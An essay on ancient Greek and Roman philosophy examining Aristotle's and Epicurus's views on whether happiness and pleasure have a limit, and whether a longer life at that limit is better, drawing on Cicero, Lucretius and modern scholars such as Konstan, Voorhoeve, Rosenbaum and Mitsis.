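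Aristotle argues against Plato that the Form of the Good would not be any more good for being eternal, since a white thing that lasts a long time is no whiter than one that lasts a day. Applied to a complete life, this means that extra years do not raise the level of happiness, though they could still raise the lifetime total. In Book IX he says that a good man would prefer one year of noble life to many ordinary years, so he does not think that length alone can make up for a lower level.

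Aristotle's remark about the brave man is the best evidence that he thought more years of happiness were worth having. He says that death pains the brave man because his life is so well worth living and he knows he is losing the greatest goods. If more years of happiness had no value for the brave man, he would lose nothing by dying.

### Happier than human

Aristotle also thinks that some beings are happier than we are. In Book X he argues that the highest happiness is contemplation, meaning thinking about truths one already understands rather than searching for them. Contemplation is the most self-sufficient activity because a wise man can do it alone, whereas a just man needs other people to treat justly. The wise man still needs food, however, and may contemplate better with colleagues.

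In Book I self-sufficiency looked like something a good either has or lacks, but here one activity has more of it than another. Gasser-Wingate suggests that Aristotle uses "self-sufficient" much as we use "tall", since a man can count as tall even if someone else is taller. On this reading, human happiness is self-sufficient because it is as self-sufficient as a human activity can be, though only a god's could be completely self-sufficient. If this is right, one of the two terms that seemed to put a limit on happiness allows for degrees.

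Aristotle works out what the gods do by elimination. It would be ridiculous to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits, bravely facing danger, or giving away money, since they have nobody to give it to. It would be tasteless to praise them for restraining bad appetites, because they have none. Yet everyone thinks they are alive and active, so they must contemplate. He concludes that happiness extends as far as contemplation does, and that those who contemplate more are happier. A life of practical virtue is happy in a secondary way. The gods' whole life is blessed, and ours is blessed so far as it contains something like their activity.

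Gier, in *Eudaimonia or Makarios*, thinks that the early books imply that only humans can be happy, and that Aristotle challenges this idea in Book X. But Aristotle had already called the gods happy in Book I, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Aristotle does say that a life of contemplation alone would be too high for a human. Schofield (2006), in *Aristotle's Political Ethics*, stresses that humans share their lives with others and so have other things to do. They also get tired, and Aristotle says in Book X that no human activity can go on without a break.

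In the *Metaphysics*, Book XII, Aristotle describes God as the eternal source of motion in the universe, whose activity is thinking. In Ross's translation, reproduced by World History Commons, Aristotle says that it is wonderful if God is always in the good state that we are sometimes in, and more wonderful if God's state is better, then adds, "And God is in a better state." Another version of *Metaphysics Book 12* has "happiness" where Ross has "good state", and ends the thought with "Nevertheless it is so." The Greek means something like "and that is how he is", which might refer only to God's always being well off. Ross's version is more natural, since Aristotle has just raised the possibility of a better state. On that reading, God's happiness never stops, because God does not get tired, and it is always greater than a human philosopher's happiness at its best.

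This need not mean that a happy human being is missing something. In Book IX Aristotle says that nobody would choose to have every good thing on condition of first becoming someone else. He observes that God already has the good, which does not help us. Each person wants good things while remaining whatever he is. Nicias could therefore admit that a god is happier than he is and still have everything it makes sense for him to want.

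Aristotle only partly agrees with the philosophers who deny that happiness can increase. He denies that we want happiness for the sake of anything else, and he probably also denies that adding another intrinsic good to it could make something better. But he never says that all happy people are equally happy, and much of what he says about fortune and contemplation implies that they are not. His later followers had to defend this position against the Stoics.

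## Epicurus: the removal of pain as the limit of pleasure

Aristotle never said how good a happy life could become, but Epicurus gave a definite answer. In *Principal Doctrines*, he writes that the magnitude of pleasure "reaches its limit in the removal of all pain" (Doctrine 3). Once the pain of want has gone, he adds, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase (Doctrine 18). If a man who has eaten enough bread to satisfy his hunger goes on to eat figs or listen to a flute, he will enjoy them, but his pleasure will be different and not greater.

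In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus connects this limit with the purpose of life. He says that all our actions aim at freedom from pain and fear. Once we are free from them, "the tempest of the soul is laid," and we have nothing left to look for. We need pleasure only when its absence pains us. He calls pleasure the beginning and end of a happy life, but he means by it "the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul," not drinking bouts, sex or expensive fish.

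In Plato's *Philebus*, Philebus praises pleasure for having no limit, and Socrates criticizes it for the same reason. Epicurus agrees with Philebus that pleasure is the good, but he thinks it has a limit and that most people could reach it. This limit applies to how well off someone can be at a given time. Whether it is better to stay at the limit for longer is a separate question.

### The body's limit and the mind's

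Bodily pleasure reaches its limit when hunger, thirst, cold and other pains stop. Konstan (2012) points out in *Epicurean Happiness* that the body reaches this limit naturally, whereas the mind must reach its own by reasoning.

It is less clear what the mind has to reason about, because the Greek of Epicurus's *Principal Doctrines, 18* is obscure at this point. One English version has the mind calculating "the pleasures themselves and the contrary pains." In Saint-Andre's version, it reasons out the things that used to frighten it. Konstan translates the clause similarly, and this reading fits the other doctrines better. In Doctrine 10, Epicurus lists the fears as thunder and other events in the sky, death, and pain. He says he would not fault profligates if their pleasures freed them from these fears and taught them to limit their desires, but a banquet satisfies hunger without removing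 the fears.

Epicurus writes that we would have no need to study nature if nothing in the sky alarmed us and we understood death and the limits of pain and desire.

The mind can also suffer more than the body. Cicero, in *About the Ends of Goods and Evils, Book I*, has an Epicurean named Torquatus explain that the body feels only what is present, while the mind is also aware of the past and future. A man with a sore knee has a sore knee. If he believes that torments await him after death, he can be miserable with nothing wrong with him. (Most scholars use the Latin title, *De Finibus*. It is the fullest surviving account of Epicurean ethics, and its author was an opponent.)

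A human being therefore has to reach two limits, but a pig only one. Konstan notes that in Epicurean psychology animals have no beliefs, so they can have neither the mental distress that false beliefs cause nor the peace of being rid of it. He writes that a pig can no more feel pleasure in the part of the soul that holds beliefs than we can feel pain in our tails. Despite this difference, critics of the school liked to compare Epicureans to pigs, and the Roman poet Horace cheerfully called himself a fat hog from Epicurus' herd.

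### Thirst, drinking and having drunk

Epicurus also divided pleasures into two kinds. In *On Choices*, a lost work that Diogenes Laertius quotes, he counted tranquillity (*ataraxia*) and freedom from pain (*aponia*) as katastematic pleasures, the pleasures of being in a certain condition. He counted joy and delight as kinetic pleasures, which involve motion.

In the second book of Cicero's dialogue, Torquatus is asked whether the pleasure of drinking when thirsty is the same as the pleasure of having quenched one's thirst. He replies that they are quite different. The pleasure of quenching thirst is kinetic, while the pleasure of having quenched it is katastematic.

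Scholars agree about the man who has quenched his thirst but disagree about the man who is still drinking. They therefore also disagree about whether kinetic pleasure occurs while pain is being removed or only once it is gone.

A. A. Long and David Sedley take Torquatus literally and think that satisfying a desire is a kinetic pleasure. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Epicurus on Εὐφροσύνη and Ἐνέργεια (DL 10.136)*, follows the Italian scholar Carlo Diano in denying this. Epicurus says in Doctrine 3 that where there is pleasure there is no pain, but a pleasure of being restored would always come mixed with the pain it was removing. The Epicurean poet Lucretius writes that the pleasure of food stops once the food has passed the palate. And a few lines after the exchange about thirst, Cicero describes kinetic pleasure as varying a painless condition. Wolfsdorf concludes that the kinetic pleasure of drinking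 is the taste of the drink, which a person with a healthy palate enjoys whether or not they are thirsty.

Konstan once held the same view as Long and Sedley but has changed his mind. He now thinks that when a hungry man has eaten half of what he needs, his stomach is partly full and partly empty. The full part is already in the good condition that Epicurus calls katastematic pleasure, while the empty part still hurts. His pleasure rises steadily as he eats, until no pain is left. On this view, kinetic pleasures are extras, such as music, sweet smells and delicious tastes, that do not fill any lack. *Epicurus' "Kinetic" and "Katastematic" Pleasures. A Reappraisal* draws the distinction differently, and counts any pleasure that removes pain as katastematic, so the thirsty man's pleasure in drinking is katastematic, as is his pleasure in having drunk.

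Konstan's version best explains why pleasure has a limit. Suppose we measure a man's pleasure by how much of him is free from pain. He comes in from the fields thirsty, at 70 per cent. One cup of water takes him to 85 and a second takes him to 100, so a third cannot take him any higher. The flute and the figs can change what being at 100 is like, but they cannot increase his pleasure, just as repainting a fully painted wall in another color does not cover any more of it.

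Epicurus never gives such figures, but he seems to think of pleasure as occupying parts of a person. In Doctrine 9 he imagines pleasures accumulating until they fill the whole body or its main parts. In Doctrine 4 he says a long illness can allow more pleasure than pain in the body, so the two can exist in one body at once. This is hard to reconcile with Doctrine 3 unless he means there that pleasure and pain never share the same *part*.

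Wolfsdorf instead reads "limit" in Doctrine 3 as a boundary that a pleasure has to stay inside. On this reading, some sensory pleasures feel more intense than others, and all of them count as pleasures as long as they stay within freedom from pain. If Epicurus meant only this, the limit would be a condition rather than a maximum. But Wolfsdorf agrees that good food can only vary the pleasure of someone who is no longer hungry, and Torquatus says that beyond painlessness pleasure cannot vary "in intensity or degree." So at least by Cicero's time, Epicureans understood the limit as a maximum.

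### A condition or an experience?

If katastematic pleasure is a condition like health, which a person may not notice for weeks, it seems odd to call it pleasure. Justin Gosling and C. C. W. Taylor argued in *The Greeks on Pleasure* (1982) that it is a familiar experience. In their view, Epicurus' goal is "a life of sensory pleasure untainted by pain," so a man who is free of pain and enjoying his dinner is having katastematic pleasure. Kinetic pleasure, on this reading, is the pleasure of returning to a normal state.

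Their best evidence comes from another lost work, *On the End*, in which Epicurus wrote that he could not conceive of the good without the pleasures of taste, sex, hearing and the sight of beautiful forms. They argue that if painlessness by itself were the good, he could have conceived of the good without these pleasures. He also held that good and bad exist only in perception, so an unfelt pleasure would be a strange choice for the highest good.

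Wolfsdorf replies that Epicurus is talking about how we come to know the good. Sensory pleasures depend on a sound condition of the senses, and so they reveal that condition. The tranquil person's life is full of meals, conversation and friends, but his tranquillity does not consist in them. Arenson (2009), in *Pleasure and the Absence of Pain*, accepts much of Gosling and Taylor's account, including the idea that everyday painless tastes and sounds are katastematic. But she objects that no scholar she knows of holds the view they attack, namely that katastematic pleasure is a state of unconsciousness, although Jeffrey Purinton comes close by arguing that we do not feel it.

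Gosling and Taylor are surely right that the highest pleasure must be an experience. Epicurus tells Menoeceus that good and evil imply awareness, and Torquatus describes the greatest pleasure as one we perceive when all pain has gone. But the experience could simply be feeling well, not a taste or a sound. This would also fit better with the idea that pleasure has a limit. Tastes and sounds vary in strength, so if the highest pleasure consisted of them, it would be hard to see why a stronger taste or sound would not increase it.

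In *Epicurus On Pleasure*, Nikolsky (2001) goes further and doubts that Epicurus made the distinction at all. According to Arenson's account of his argument, Cicero probably took the distinction from Antiochus of Ascalon, who used a standard scheme to classify the ends that different schools proposed. The scheme treated Epicurus's position as a compromise between the Cyrenaics, whose end was pleasure in motion, and Hieronymus of Rhodes, whose end was the absence of pain. Nikolsky thinks that for Epicurus, "motion" and "painlessness" describe the same event, in which something acts on the body and brings it into its natural state.

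Epicurus never draws the distinction in his surviving letters or in the *Principal Doctrines*, which supports Nikolsky's view. The quotation from *On Choices* counts against it. Diogenes Laertius also names three other works in which Epicurus recognised both sorts of pleasure, and he quotes Epicurus' associate Metrodorus to the same effect. Nikolsky objects that the *On Choices* quotation gives joy and delight (*euphrosyne*) as its examples of kinetic pleasure, and that both are pleasures of the mind. Wolfsdorf uses a long survey of Greek usage to argue that only Plato and writers under his influence confined *euphrosyne* to the mind, and that Epicurus could use it for a bodily pleasure as other Greeks did.

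The distinction is therefore very probably Epicurus' own, though Cicero may have made it more prominent than Epicurus did. The limit of pleasure does not depend on the distinction, since Epicurus states that limit in Doctrines 3 and 18 without using either term.

### Why should no pain mean the most pleasure?

Torquatus argues for this limit in the first book of Cicero's *De Finibus*. He leaves out the sixth step below, but his conclusion seems to need something like it.

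1. When a pain goes away, we are glad to be rid of it.
2. Whatever gladdens us is a pleasure.
3. So being rid of pain is a pleasure.
4. Anyone who is aware of his own condition feels either pleasure or pain, and there is no state in between.
5. So anyone who is aware of his condition and has no pain at all is feeling pleasure.
6. When all pain has gone, nothing remains to be removed.
7. So his pleasure is then as great as it can be.

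The first three steps concern relief, which fades. A woman whose toothache stops at noon is delighted at first but has forgotten about it by evening. For Epicurus, her evening must be pleasant too. This depends on step 4, which Torquatus states without proving. Plato's Socrates thought there was a third condition, neither pleasant nor painful, and her evening seems to be an example. An Epicurean would reply that she still feels well and has stopped noticing only because she is busy with other things.

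Torquatus describes a statue in Athens of the Stoic Chrysippus holding out his hand, which commemorated an argument he was fond of. Your hand, in its present condition, wants nothing. If pleasure were a good, the hand would want it, so pleasure is not a good. Torquatus thinks this argument works against the Cyrenaics, because a hand at rest has none of the lively sensations they call pleasure and does not miss them. But it fails against Epicurus, who would say that the hand wants no pleasure because it already has it. However, a hand that had no pleasure and needed none would also want nothing, so the example cannot show whether the hand's condition is pleasant or neutral.

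Step 7 is the weakest. Even if being without pain is pleasant, it need not be the *most* pleasant condition possible. A shirt with no dirt on it is as clean as a shirt can be, but a man with no debts is not as rich as a man can be. Denying that there is a neutral state does not change this. If every pleasant moment scores above zero, every painful one below, and none exactly zero, then step 4 is true, but a pleasant moment can still score 1, 10 or 1,000.

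Epicurus has to show that pleasure has an upper limit, as cleanness does and wealth does not. In the Letter to Menoeceus he argues that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us, so a person without pain lacks none. But people can benefit from things they did not miss. A woman who has never heard music may feel no pain at its absence, and her first concert may still be the best evening of her life. Epicurus can reply that the concert gave her a different pleasure, not a greater one, but that is the claim he has to prove.

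Epicurus has a stronger argument if he appeals to nature. On Konstan's reading, pleasure is how a living thing feels when everything in it is working as it should, and pain is the feeling of something lacking or damaged. Once nothing is wrong, there is nothing left to put right, so pleasure cannot increase. This does make pleasure resemble cleanness. Aristotle would have objected that one healthy man can be healthier than another, though Epicurus could answer that the less healthy one must still have something wrong with him. Epicurus must also maintain that the thrill of the concert, however intense, does not add to the *amount* of her pleasure, and few people would agree unless they already accepted his theory.

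Torquatus does not seem fully convinced that freedom from pain is the greatest pleasure. He describes the best life imaginable as one with "numerous and vivid pleasures" of body and mind as well as freedom from pain, and only then says that it could not improve. Later he says that we can have no greater good than freedom from pain and sorrow *coupled with* the highest pleasures of body and mind. If painlessness were the maximum, he could have left the other pleasures out. Perhaps he is only trying to win over a Roman audience.

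### Three classes of desire

Epicurus thought the limit was easy to reach, and he based this on a classification of desires. Some are natural and necessary, and we need to satisfy them to be happy, to be free from bodily discomfort, or to stay alive. Others are natural but not necessary, such as the desire for fancy food. The rest are neither natural nor necessary and come from false opinions, as when people want fame or power because they think it will make them safe.

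Epicurus counts a desire as unnecessary if it causes no pain when it goes unsatisfied (Doctrine 26). Since pleasure reaches its limit when pain is absent, only the necessary desires can keep anyone from that limit, and they are easy to satisfy. He says that bread and water give the highest pleasure to someone who needs them, and that plain food gives as much pleasure as a costly diet once the pain of hunger has gone.

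Necessary desires also have a stopping point. A thirsty man is satisfied after perhaps a litre of water, but an orator who wants to be admired cannot say how much applause would be enough. Epicurus writes that the wealth nature requires "has its bounds and is easy to procure," while the wealth that vain fancies require has no limit. Callicles in the *Gorgias* wanted to make his desires as large as possible and then satisfy them. Epicurus also arrives at a life with no unsatisfied desires, but he does so by giving up the ones that cannot be satisfied.

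Epicurus does not object to luxury itself. He thinks that those who need it least enjoy it most, and Konstan cites Raphael Woolf's argument that an Epicurean should choose plenty when it is readily available. A rich Epicurean may therefore dine on fish and a poor one on barley bread, but if neither is in pain or afraid, they are equally happy.

Reaching the limit may be harder than Epicurus suggests. Konstan adds that people need a basic level of prosperity, without civil war or a vastly unequal distribution of wealth. Illness is a worse problem. Epicurus says that severe pain is short and that long illnesses allow more pleasure than pain, which is untrue of many illnesses. Even where it is true, a woman with mild arthritis will never be entirely free from pain, so she will always be a little below the limit. She can still be happy on Torquatus's account, since he says the wise man is always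 happy because his pleasures always outweigh his pains. But then one happy Epicurean can be better off than another, and only those who reach the limit have a happiness that cannot increase.

### Corpses, words and the pleasures of tranquillity

The Cyrenaics thought pleasure was a motion, and they compared the painless state Epicurus recommended to that of a corpse or someone asleep. Callicles had made a similar objection in Plato's Gorgias, where he said that if people who need nothing were happy, stones would be happy too.

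The Cyrenaics' example of a corpse is easy to answer. Epicurus holds that the dead have no awareness and that nothing is good or bad without awareness, so a corpse cannot have the greatest pleasure or any lesser degree of it. The same is true of a man in a dreamless sleep. A better example for the Cyrenaics would have been a man dozing on a couch after lunch, just awake enough to know that he is comfortable, with nothing on his mind. Doctrines 3 and 18 imply that he has as much pleasure as he had at his daughter's wedding, and as much as anyone can have.

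In the second book of *De Finibus*, Cicero tells Torquatus that either Epicurus or everyone else does not know what pleasure is. Everyone else, he says, uses the word for an agreeable feeling that stirs the senses. Cicero says that being without pain is different from having pleasure, and that Epicurus tries to treat them as the same thing. In Cicero's view, Epicurus should have followed Hieronymus, who made painlessness the end without calling it pleasure, or Aristippus, who stuck to agreeable feelings, or else admitted that he had two ends.

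Wolfsdorf answers that both kinds of pleasure are free from pain, which is what makes something a pleasure for Epicurus. He leaves open whether Epicurus was justified in this view. Arenson proposes that both are ways of perceiving the healthy working of the organism, either while it is being restored or once it is sound. This gives the two kinds something positive in common, so Epicurus need not be confused. But Cicero still has a point about the word, because if Epicurus uses "pleasure" for the feeling of being in good order, his claim that pleasure has a maximum is more believable, but he has not shown that what Cicero and everybody else meant by "pleasure" has one.

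Modern critics have also doubted that such a quiet life could contain the most pleasure. The economist Ken Binmore cannot see why a "blissless tranquility" should justify giving up innocent pleasures, and perhaps some less innocent ones. Julia Annas, a historian of ancient philosophy, finds the tranquil life too passive.

*The Pleasures of Tranquillity* (Voorhoeve, 2021) gives the fullest reply to such doubts by listing what a tranquil person can enjoy. He is glad to be healthy and free from worry, especially when he remembers how he used to feel or sees how troubled other people are. He is proud of having freed himself by thinking clearly and changing his desires. He feels secure, because he has what he needs and expects to keep it. He has a sense of control over his life, which psychologists have linked to happiness and resilience. Because nothing distracts him, he can be fully absorbed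 in what he is doing, such as eating, talking with friends or studying philosophy.

This answers the charge of passivity, since a person can be absorbed only in doing something. It also partly answers Binmore, because innocent pleasures remain available and are better without anxiety. It is less successful as a defense of the *limit*. Pride, a sense of control and absorption all come in degrees, so one tranquil person might have more of these pleasures than another. Someone who had never been anxious would be just as free from pain but would have no victory over anxiety to be proud of. Voorhoeve claims only that the tranquil life is excellent and better than most lives, and he offers no way of measuring pleasures that would show it to be the most pleasant life possible.

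Voorhoeve also gives up the idea that pleasure is all that matters. Suppose a credulous man is calm all his life because he believes, for no good reason, that the gods will protect him, and by luck no harm ever comes to him. Voorhoeve thinks this man has a good life but not an excellent one, because his peace of mind did not come from understanding the world. Voorhoeve admits that this reading of Epicurus is unorthodox, since most scholars think Epicurus held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

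Voorhoeve also acknowledges that tranquillity requires sacrifices. An Epicurean has to avoid setting his heart on risky projects, and he should choose friends who are unlikely to come to harm. He can fill his days with interesting pursuits, but only as an amateur might, without feeling that much depends on his success. Voorhoeve concedes that it may be better, and more admirable, to live ambitiously and open-heartedly and put up with the worry.

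## Epicurus on long life, early death and the gods

Epicurus appears to deny that we gain pleasure by living longer. In Doctrine 19 he writes that unlimited time and limited time "afford an equal amount of pleasure," provided we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. If there is a limit to how pleasant life can be at any one time, a long life might otherwise seem all the more valuable, since staying at that limit for longer would be the only way to get more pleasure.

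Epicurus explains that the body treats pleasure as having no limit and would need unlimited time to provide it. The mind works out where the body's limit lies, gets rid of its fears about eternity and so makes life "complete and perfect," after which it no longer needs unlimited time. The mind does not avoid pleasure, but at death it does not think it has missed any of the best life (Doctrine 20). Anyone who understands this knows how easy it is to remove the pain of want, and no longer needs things that people can get only by struggling for them (Doctrine 21).

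Suppose Chloe and Myrto both become perfectly tranquil at forty. Chloe dies at forty-one and Myrto at eighty. Epicurus seems to imply that Chloe lost nothing by dying early.

The limit on pleasure's intensity does not imply that a longer life is no better, because the lifetime total can keep growing. If the limit is 10 a year, Chloe's total from the age of forty is 10 and Myrto's is 400. So Epicurus needs a further premise, either that Myrto's extra 390 does not make her life any better or that adding up the years is the wrong way to judge a life. The classicist David Furley complained that Epicurus offered only dogma here, not an argument.

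In his best-known argument about death, Epicurus tells Menoeceus that death is nothing to us because good and bad require awareness and the dead have none. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, points out that this shows only that death is not bad *in itself*. It may still be bad by comparison, if the person would otherwise have had more good years.

### Nature's speech

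Lucretius takes up this complaint in the third book of *On the Nature of Things*, where Nature rebukes a man who laments that he must die. If he has enjoyed his life, she asks, why does he not leave like a guest who has eaten his fill? If he has let every good thing run away as though through a sieve, why does he want more to waste? She cannot invent anything new to please him, because "all things are always the same," and they would still be the same if he never died. She is harsher with an old man who weeps. She tells him that he has always longed for what he did not have and despised what he had, so his life is incomplete when death comes.

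Asmis argues in *Love It or Leave It* that Nature is so rude because she is speaking only to people who lament too much. Asmis also thinks Nature is stating a fact about the world rather than commenting on one man's jaded mood. The same kinds of pleasure are always available to people, and an ordinary lifetime is long enough to have one's fill of them.

The old man suits Lucretius's argument because he shows that a long life can still be incomplete. The sieve recalls the fable of the leaky jars in Plato's *Gorgias*. But the contented guest does not prove that Chloe lost nothing. A man who is too full to enjoy another plate tonight would still be sorry to hear that there will be no breakfast. Nature's lack of new pleasures removes only one reason for wanting to live longer, since someone who loves swimming in the same lake every morning can want to live longer to keep doing it.

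### More of a good thing

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued this point in 1973 using Lucretius's own phrase, the "rewards of life." In the passage that Voorhoeve quotes, Williams compares someone who dies very young, before gaining any of these rewards, with someone who enjoys them to a ripe old age. He argues that if the rewards are valuable, then "more of them is better than less," and death is sometimes an evil.

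An Epicurean can agree that a very short life may fall short of happiness. Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BCE, wrote that some young people die miserably because it takes time to find the best way of living and become tranquil. Asmis adds that for Lucretius the rewards of life, such as children's kisses, paintings and poems, are sources of pleasure and not pleasures themselves. An Epicurean could therefore say that having more of them at once varies a tranquil person's pleasure without increasing it. Neither reply settles the case of Chloe and Myrto, who both reached the limit of pleasure and differ only in how long they stayed there.

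Williams did not think that endless life would be good. In the same essay he discusses a singer who took an elixir and lived for more than three hundred years, until she was so bored that singing and silence were the same to her. Her level of happiness had therefore fallen, so her case does not show that more time at the *highest* level is worth nothing. Epicurus's gods, by contrast, live for ever without getting bored.

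In the second book of *De Finibus*, Cicero argues that if pleasure does not become greater by lasting longer, neither does pain. But longer pain is worse, he says, so pleasure must get better the longer it lasts. Rosenbaum (1990), in *Epicurus on Pleasure and the Complete Life*, answers that duration affects the two differently. A man's thirst gets worse until he finds water, but once he has drunk enough, his freedom from thirst does not keep growing.

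That is true, but it concerns intensity. Everyone would choose a day of toothache over a week of equally bad toothache. Epicurus seems to agree, because he consoles people by saying that extreme pain is brief (Doctrine 4) and that nothing terrible lasts for ever or even for long (Doctrine 28). This would be no comfort if the length of a pain did not matter. So he has to explain why length matters for pain but not for freedom from pain.

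### Complete at every moment

Rosenbaum thinks the nature of katastematic pleasure explains this. He compares it to complete health, which a person either has or does not have. Someone who is completely healthy today does not become healthier by staying completely healthy for another year. If complete health were the highest good, a person would have that good in full as soon as she was completely healthy. In the same way, Rosenbaum says, a happy eighty-year-old's life is no more valuable than a happy sixty-year-old's.

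Furley had already considered this comparison and was not satisfied with it. He granted that it may be irrational to want *greater* health when one's health is perfect, but he saw nothing irrational in wanting *more* of it. Rosenbaum replies that some desires are neither rational nor irrational. Most people would choose fifty years of perfect pleasure over twenty-five, but this shows only that they prefer the longer life, not that they have a good reason to prefer it.

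Rosenbaum is right that wanting something is not a reason for it, but Epicurus supplies one. He tells Menoeceus that all pleasure is good, and that we should pass over a pleasure when a greater annoyance would follow from it. Another tranquil year would be pleasant for Chloe and bring no annoyance, so by Epicurus's own rule she had a reason to choose it. The comparison with health works only if the aim is to reach the state rather than to remain in it. Pleasure is more like the view from a summit than like the climb. Staying another hour adds nothing to the climb, but a climber who came for the view has a reason to stay.

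Gisela Striker, another historian of philosophy, objects that a complete life takes time. She compares it to an opera. People who go want to see all of it, and nobody would tell them that one act is as good as three. She thinks most people who fear death are afraid of dying before the last act, while Epicurus argued against the fear of being dead.

Rosenbaum answers that nobody can say what the acts of a human life are. A career could always be more successful, and someone who has lived to see grandchildren could have lived to see great-grandchildren. He proposes that Epicurus was thinking of complete *living*, and that a person lives completely whenever he is free from pain and absorbed in what he is doing. On this view, a woman who dies halfway through translating the *Iliad* still lived completely during her mornings at the desk. Rosenbaum admits that he has described this idea without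 arguing for it.

The idea is close to Aristotle's remark that pleasure, like seeing, is complete at any moment. But Aristotle also thought that happiness needs a complete life, and at least one Epicurean, Philodemus, seems to have thought it needs some length of time too. He says that the wise man has obtained the greatest good once he has become wise "and lived on for a quantity of time." Asmis takes him to mean that a complete life includes a stretch of happy living, though no Epicurean source says how long. Once he has lived that long, Philodemus writes, the wise man goes about ready for burial and enjoys a single day as if it were eternity.

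### The time before birth

Soon after Nature's speech, Lucretius tells his readers to look back at the eternity before they were born. It was nothing to them, and he calls it a mirror of the time after they die. Mitsis (1988), in *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life*, thinks these lines contain the missing defence of Doctrine 19. If people valued the length of their lives, they would regret not being born earlier as much as they regret dying. Hardly anyone does, so perhaps people do not value length for its own sake and have no good reason to start.

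Mitsis imagines a man who believes he is thirty, then learns that his adoption agency made a mistake and he is twenty-nine. He does not mind at all that he has lived a year less than he thought, but he would mind very much if he learned that he was going to die a year sooner.

The philosopher Derek Parfit defended this difference in attitude with a case about pain. A patient wakes up in hospital and cannot remember whether he has had his surgery. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. He hopes it was the ten hours, although that would mean far more pain in his life. Parfit thought it rational to care more about the future in this way, and if he is right, it can also be rational to mind dying early more than being born late.

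Mitsis replies that nobody experiences being dead, and that people care equally about past and future events they do not experience. For example, if a friend secretly hates you for a year and you never find out, you have no reason to prefer that the year already be over.

This reply fails because Chloe loses thirty-nine years of pleasure that she would have felt, whereas the secret hatred is an unfelt harm. Mitsis notes that Brueckner and Fischer make much the same point, and he answers that people value some experienced goods, such as having learned a language, equally whether they are past or future. That may be true of achievements, but the Epicurean good is freedom from pain, and Parfit's patient shows how differently people feel about pain once it is over.

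Mitsis himself sees a further difficulty. A reader could make his attitudes match by regretting *both* his late birth and his death. Mitsis suggests that Epicurus thought it rational to care only about what we can control, and that ultimately we control neither when we are born nor when we die. But people have some control over when they die. A man who gives up smoking may well gain ten years, and Epicurus has not shown that the man gains nothing of value.

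### Wanting tomorrow only if it comes

Voorhoeve looks for the premise in the desires of a tranquil person. He accepts that death harms people whenever living longer would have made their lives better, so he has to show that a longer life would not have been better for someone like Chloe.

Voorhoeve starts from the dangers of ancient life. By modern estimates, fewer than half of all people reached the age of twenty, and a twenty-year-old had an 8 per cent chance of dying within five years. Anyone who badly wanted a long life had good reason to be anxious, and an anxious person has not reached the limit of pleasure. Voorhoeve's Epicurean therefore learns to want future pleasures only on the condition that she is alive. Chloe, for example, wants to spend next year peacefully with her friends if she is alive, but she does not want to be alive next year in order to do so. Death cannot frustrate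 this desire, and it cannot frustrate her desires about what happens after she dies. Epicurus himself had such desires, and made a will that provided for his school and for the children of his friend Metrodorus.

Voorhoeve then adds the premise that nothing is bad for a reasonable, well-informed adult unless it frustrates one of their desires. Chloe has no desire that death would frustrate, so dying is not bad for her. Her life was complete once she became tranquil.

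This is the most careful of the defences, and it fits a saying of Epicurus that Voorhoeve quotes: "He who has least need of tomorrow will most gladly greet tomorrow." But it is hard to reconcile with the view that pleasure is always good. Chloe knows exactly how pleasant tomorrow would be. If that pleasure would be good for her, it is odd to say that it would be no better for her to have it than to go without it.

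The argument also depends on how dangerous the world is. Someone who could count on living another two hundred years might want all of them without being anxious. Death could then frustrate that desire, so on Voorhoeve's premise it could be bad for them even though they had reached the limit of pleasure. Voorhoeve does not claim that Epicurus held this view in every detail.

### The whole day and the sunset

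A. A. Long and David Sedley read Doctrine 19 as a more modest claim, which needs no further premise. As Mitsis reports their view, Epicurus means only that people can reach the same *level* of pleasure in a finite time as in an infinite one. Repeating a pleasure does not raise it higher, and we do not need infinite time to learn its limit. On this reading, Chloe and Myrto both reached 10, but Myrto's life was still better.

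Sedley has since explained how a finite life can be complete on this reading. He thinks Epicurus believed that the mind can enjoy a whole life from any point within it, as a person can enjoy a whole day, sunset included. It does this by reliving past pleasures and looking forward to later ones, including a peaceful end. More time brings more pleasure, so it is better not to die young. But a life is not worth less just because it is finite, and even someone who dies early may have enjoyed life as a complete whole.

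The Greek allows this reading. Epicurus writes that infinite and finite time have "equal pleasure," and the English translators added the word "amount." He says we measure the *limits* of pleasure by reason, and he had just discussed those limits in Doctrine 18. Any reading that adds up the years would also make the doctrine plainly false, since an endless life at level 10 has an infinite total and Myrto's does not.

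Mitsis objects that if Long and Sedley are right, Epicurus cannot say that death takes nothing away from a happy person. At the end of Doctrine 20, the dying mind does not think it has fallen short of the best life, but it has fallen short if a longer life would have been better. Sedley could answer that "the best life" is a kind of life, just as the best wine is a kind of wine, and a glass of the best wine is as good a wine as a bottle of it.

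Mitsis also cites the *Letter to Menoeceus*, where Epicurus says that a wise man chooses the most pleasant food, not simply the largest helping, and likewise enjoys the most pleasant time, not the longest. Mitsis takes this to mean that Epicurus was thinking about quantities. However, Epicurus is comparing a long time with a more pleasant one, not two equally pleasant times of different lengths.

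Sedley's reading gives Epicurus a much better position, because it requires only that pleasure has a limit in intensity, but this position is probably weaker than the one he wanted. He wanted people to stop thinking of death as a loss, and Lucretius, who writes that living on produces no new pleasure, certainly read him that way. If Epicurus did believe that extra years at the limit are worth nothing, neither he nor his defenders have given a convincing reason for this.

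### Rivalling Zeus

Cicero has one more objection, which concerns the gods. Epicurus always describes a god as happy and everlasting. But if time adds nothing to happiness, Cicero says, then without his everlasting life "Jove is not happier than Epicurus," since both of them have the highest good. (He allows that a Stoic, who thinks virtue is the only good, can consistently deny that time adds to happiness. He is complaining about a hedonist who denies it.)

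Cicero finds this absurd, but Epicurus would have agreed with it. He ends the letter to Menoeceus by promising that anyone who practises his teaching will "live as a god among men." The *Vatican Sayings*, a collection of Epicurean maxims preserved in a Vatican manuscript, go further. According to Saying 33, the body cries out not to be hungry, thirsty or cold, and anyone who is free of these and expects to remain so can rival the gods in happiness. The version on EpicureanFriends, a website devoted to the school, has "even Zeus" instead of "the gods." An editor added the name to the Greek, probably correctly, since the later writer Aelian reports that Epicurus offered to compete with Zeus if he had barley bread and water.

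Epicurus can also explain why he calls a god both happy and everlasting. He tells Menoeceus that people ordinarily think of a god as immortal and blessed, and that we should not believe anything that conflicts with either attribute. The two are different, and a god's immortality need not be what makes him blessed.

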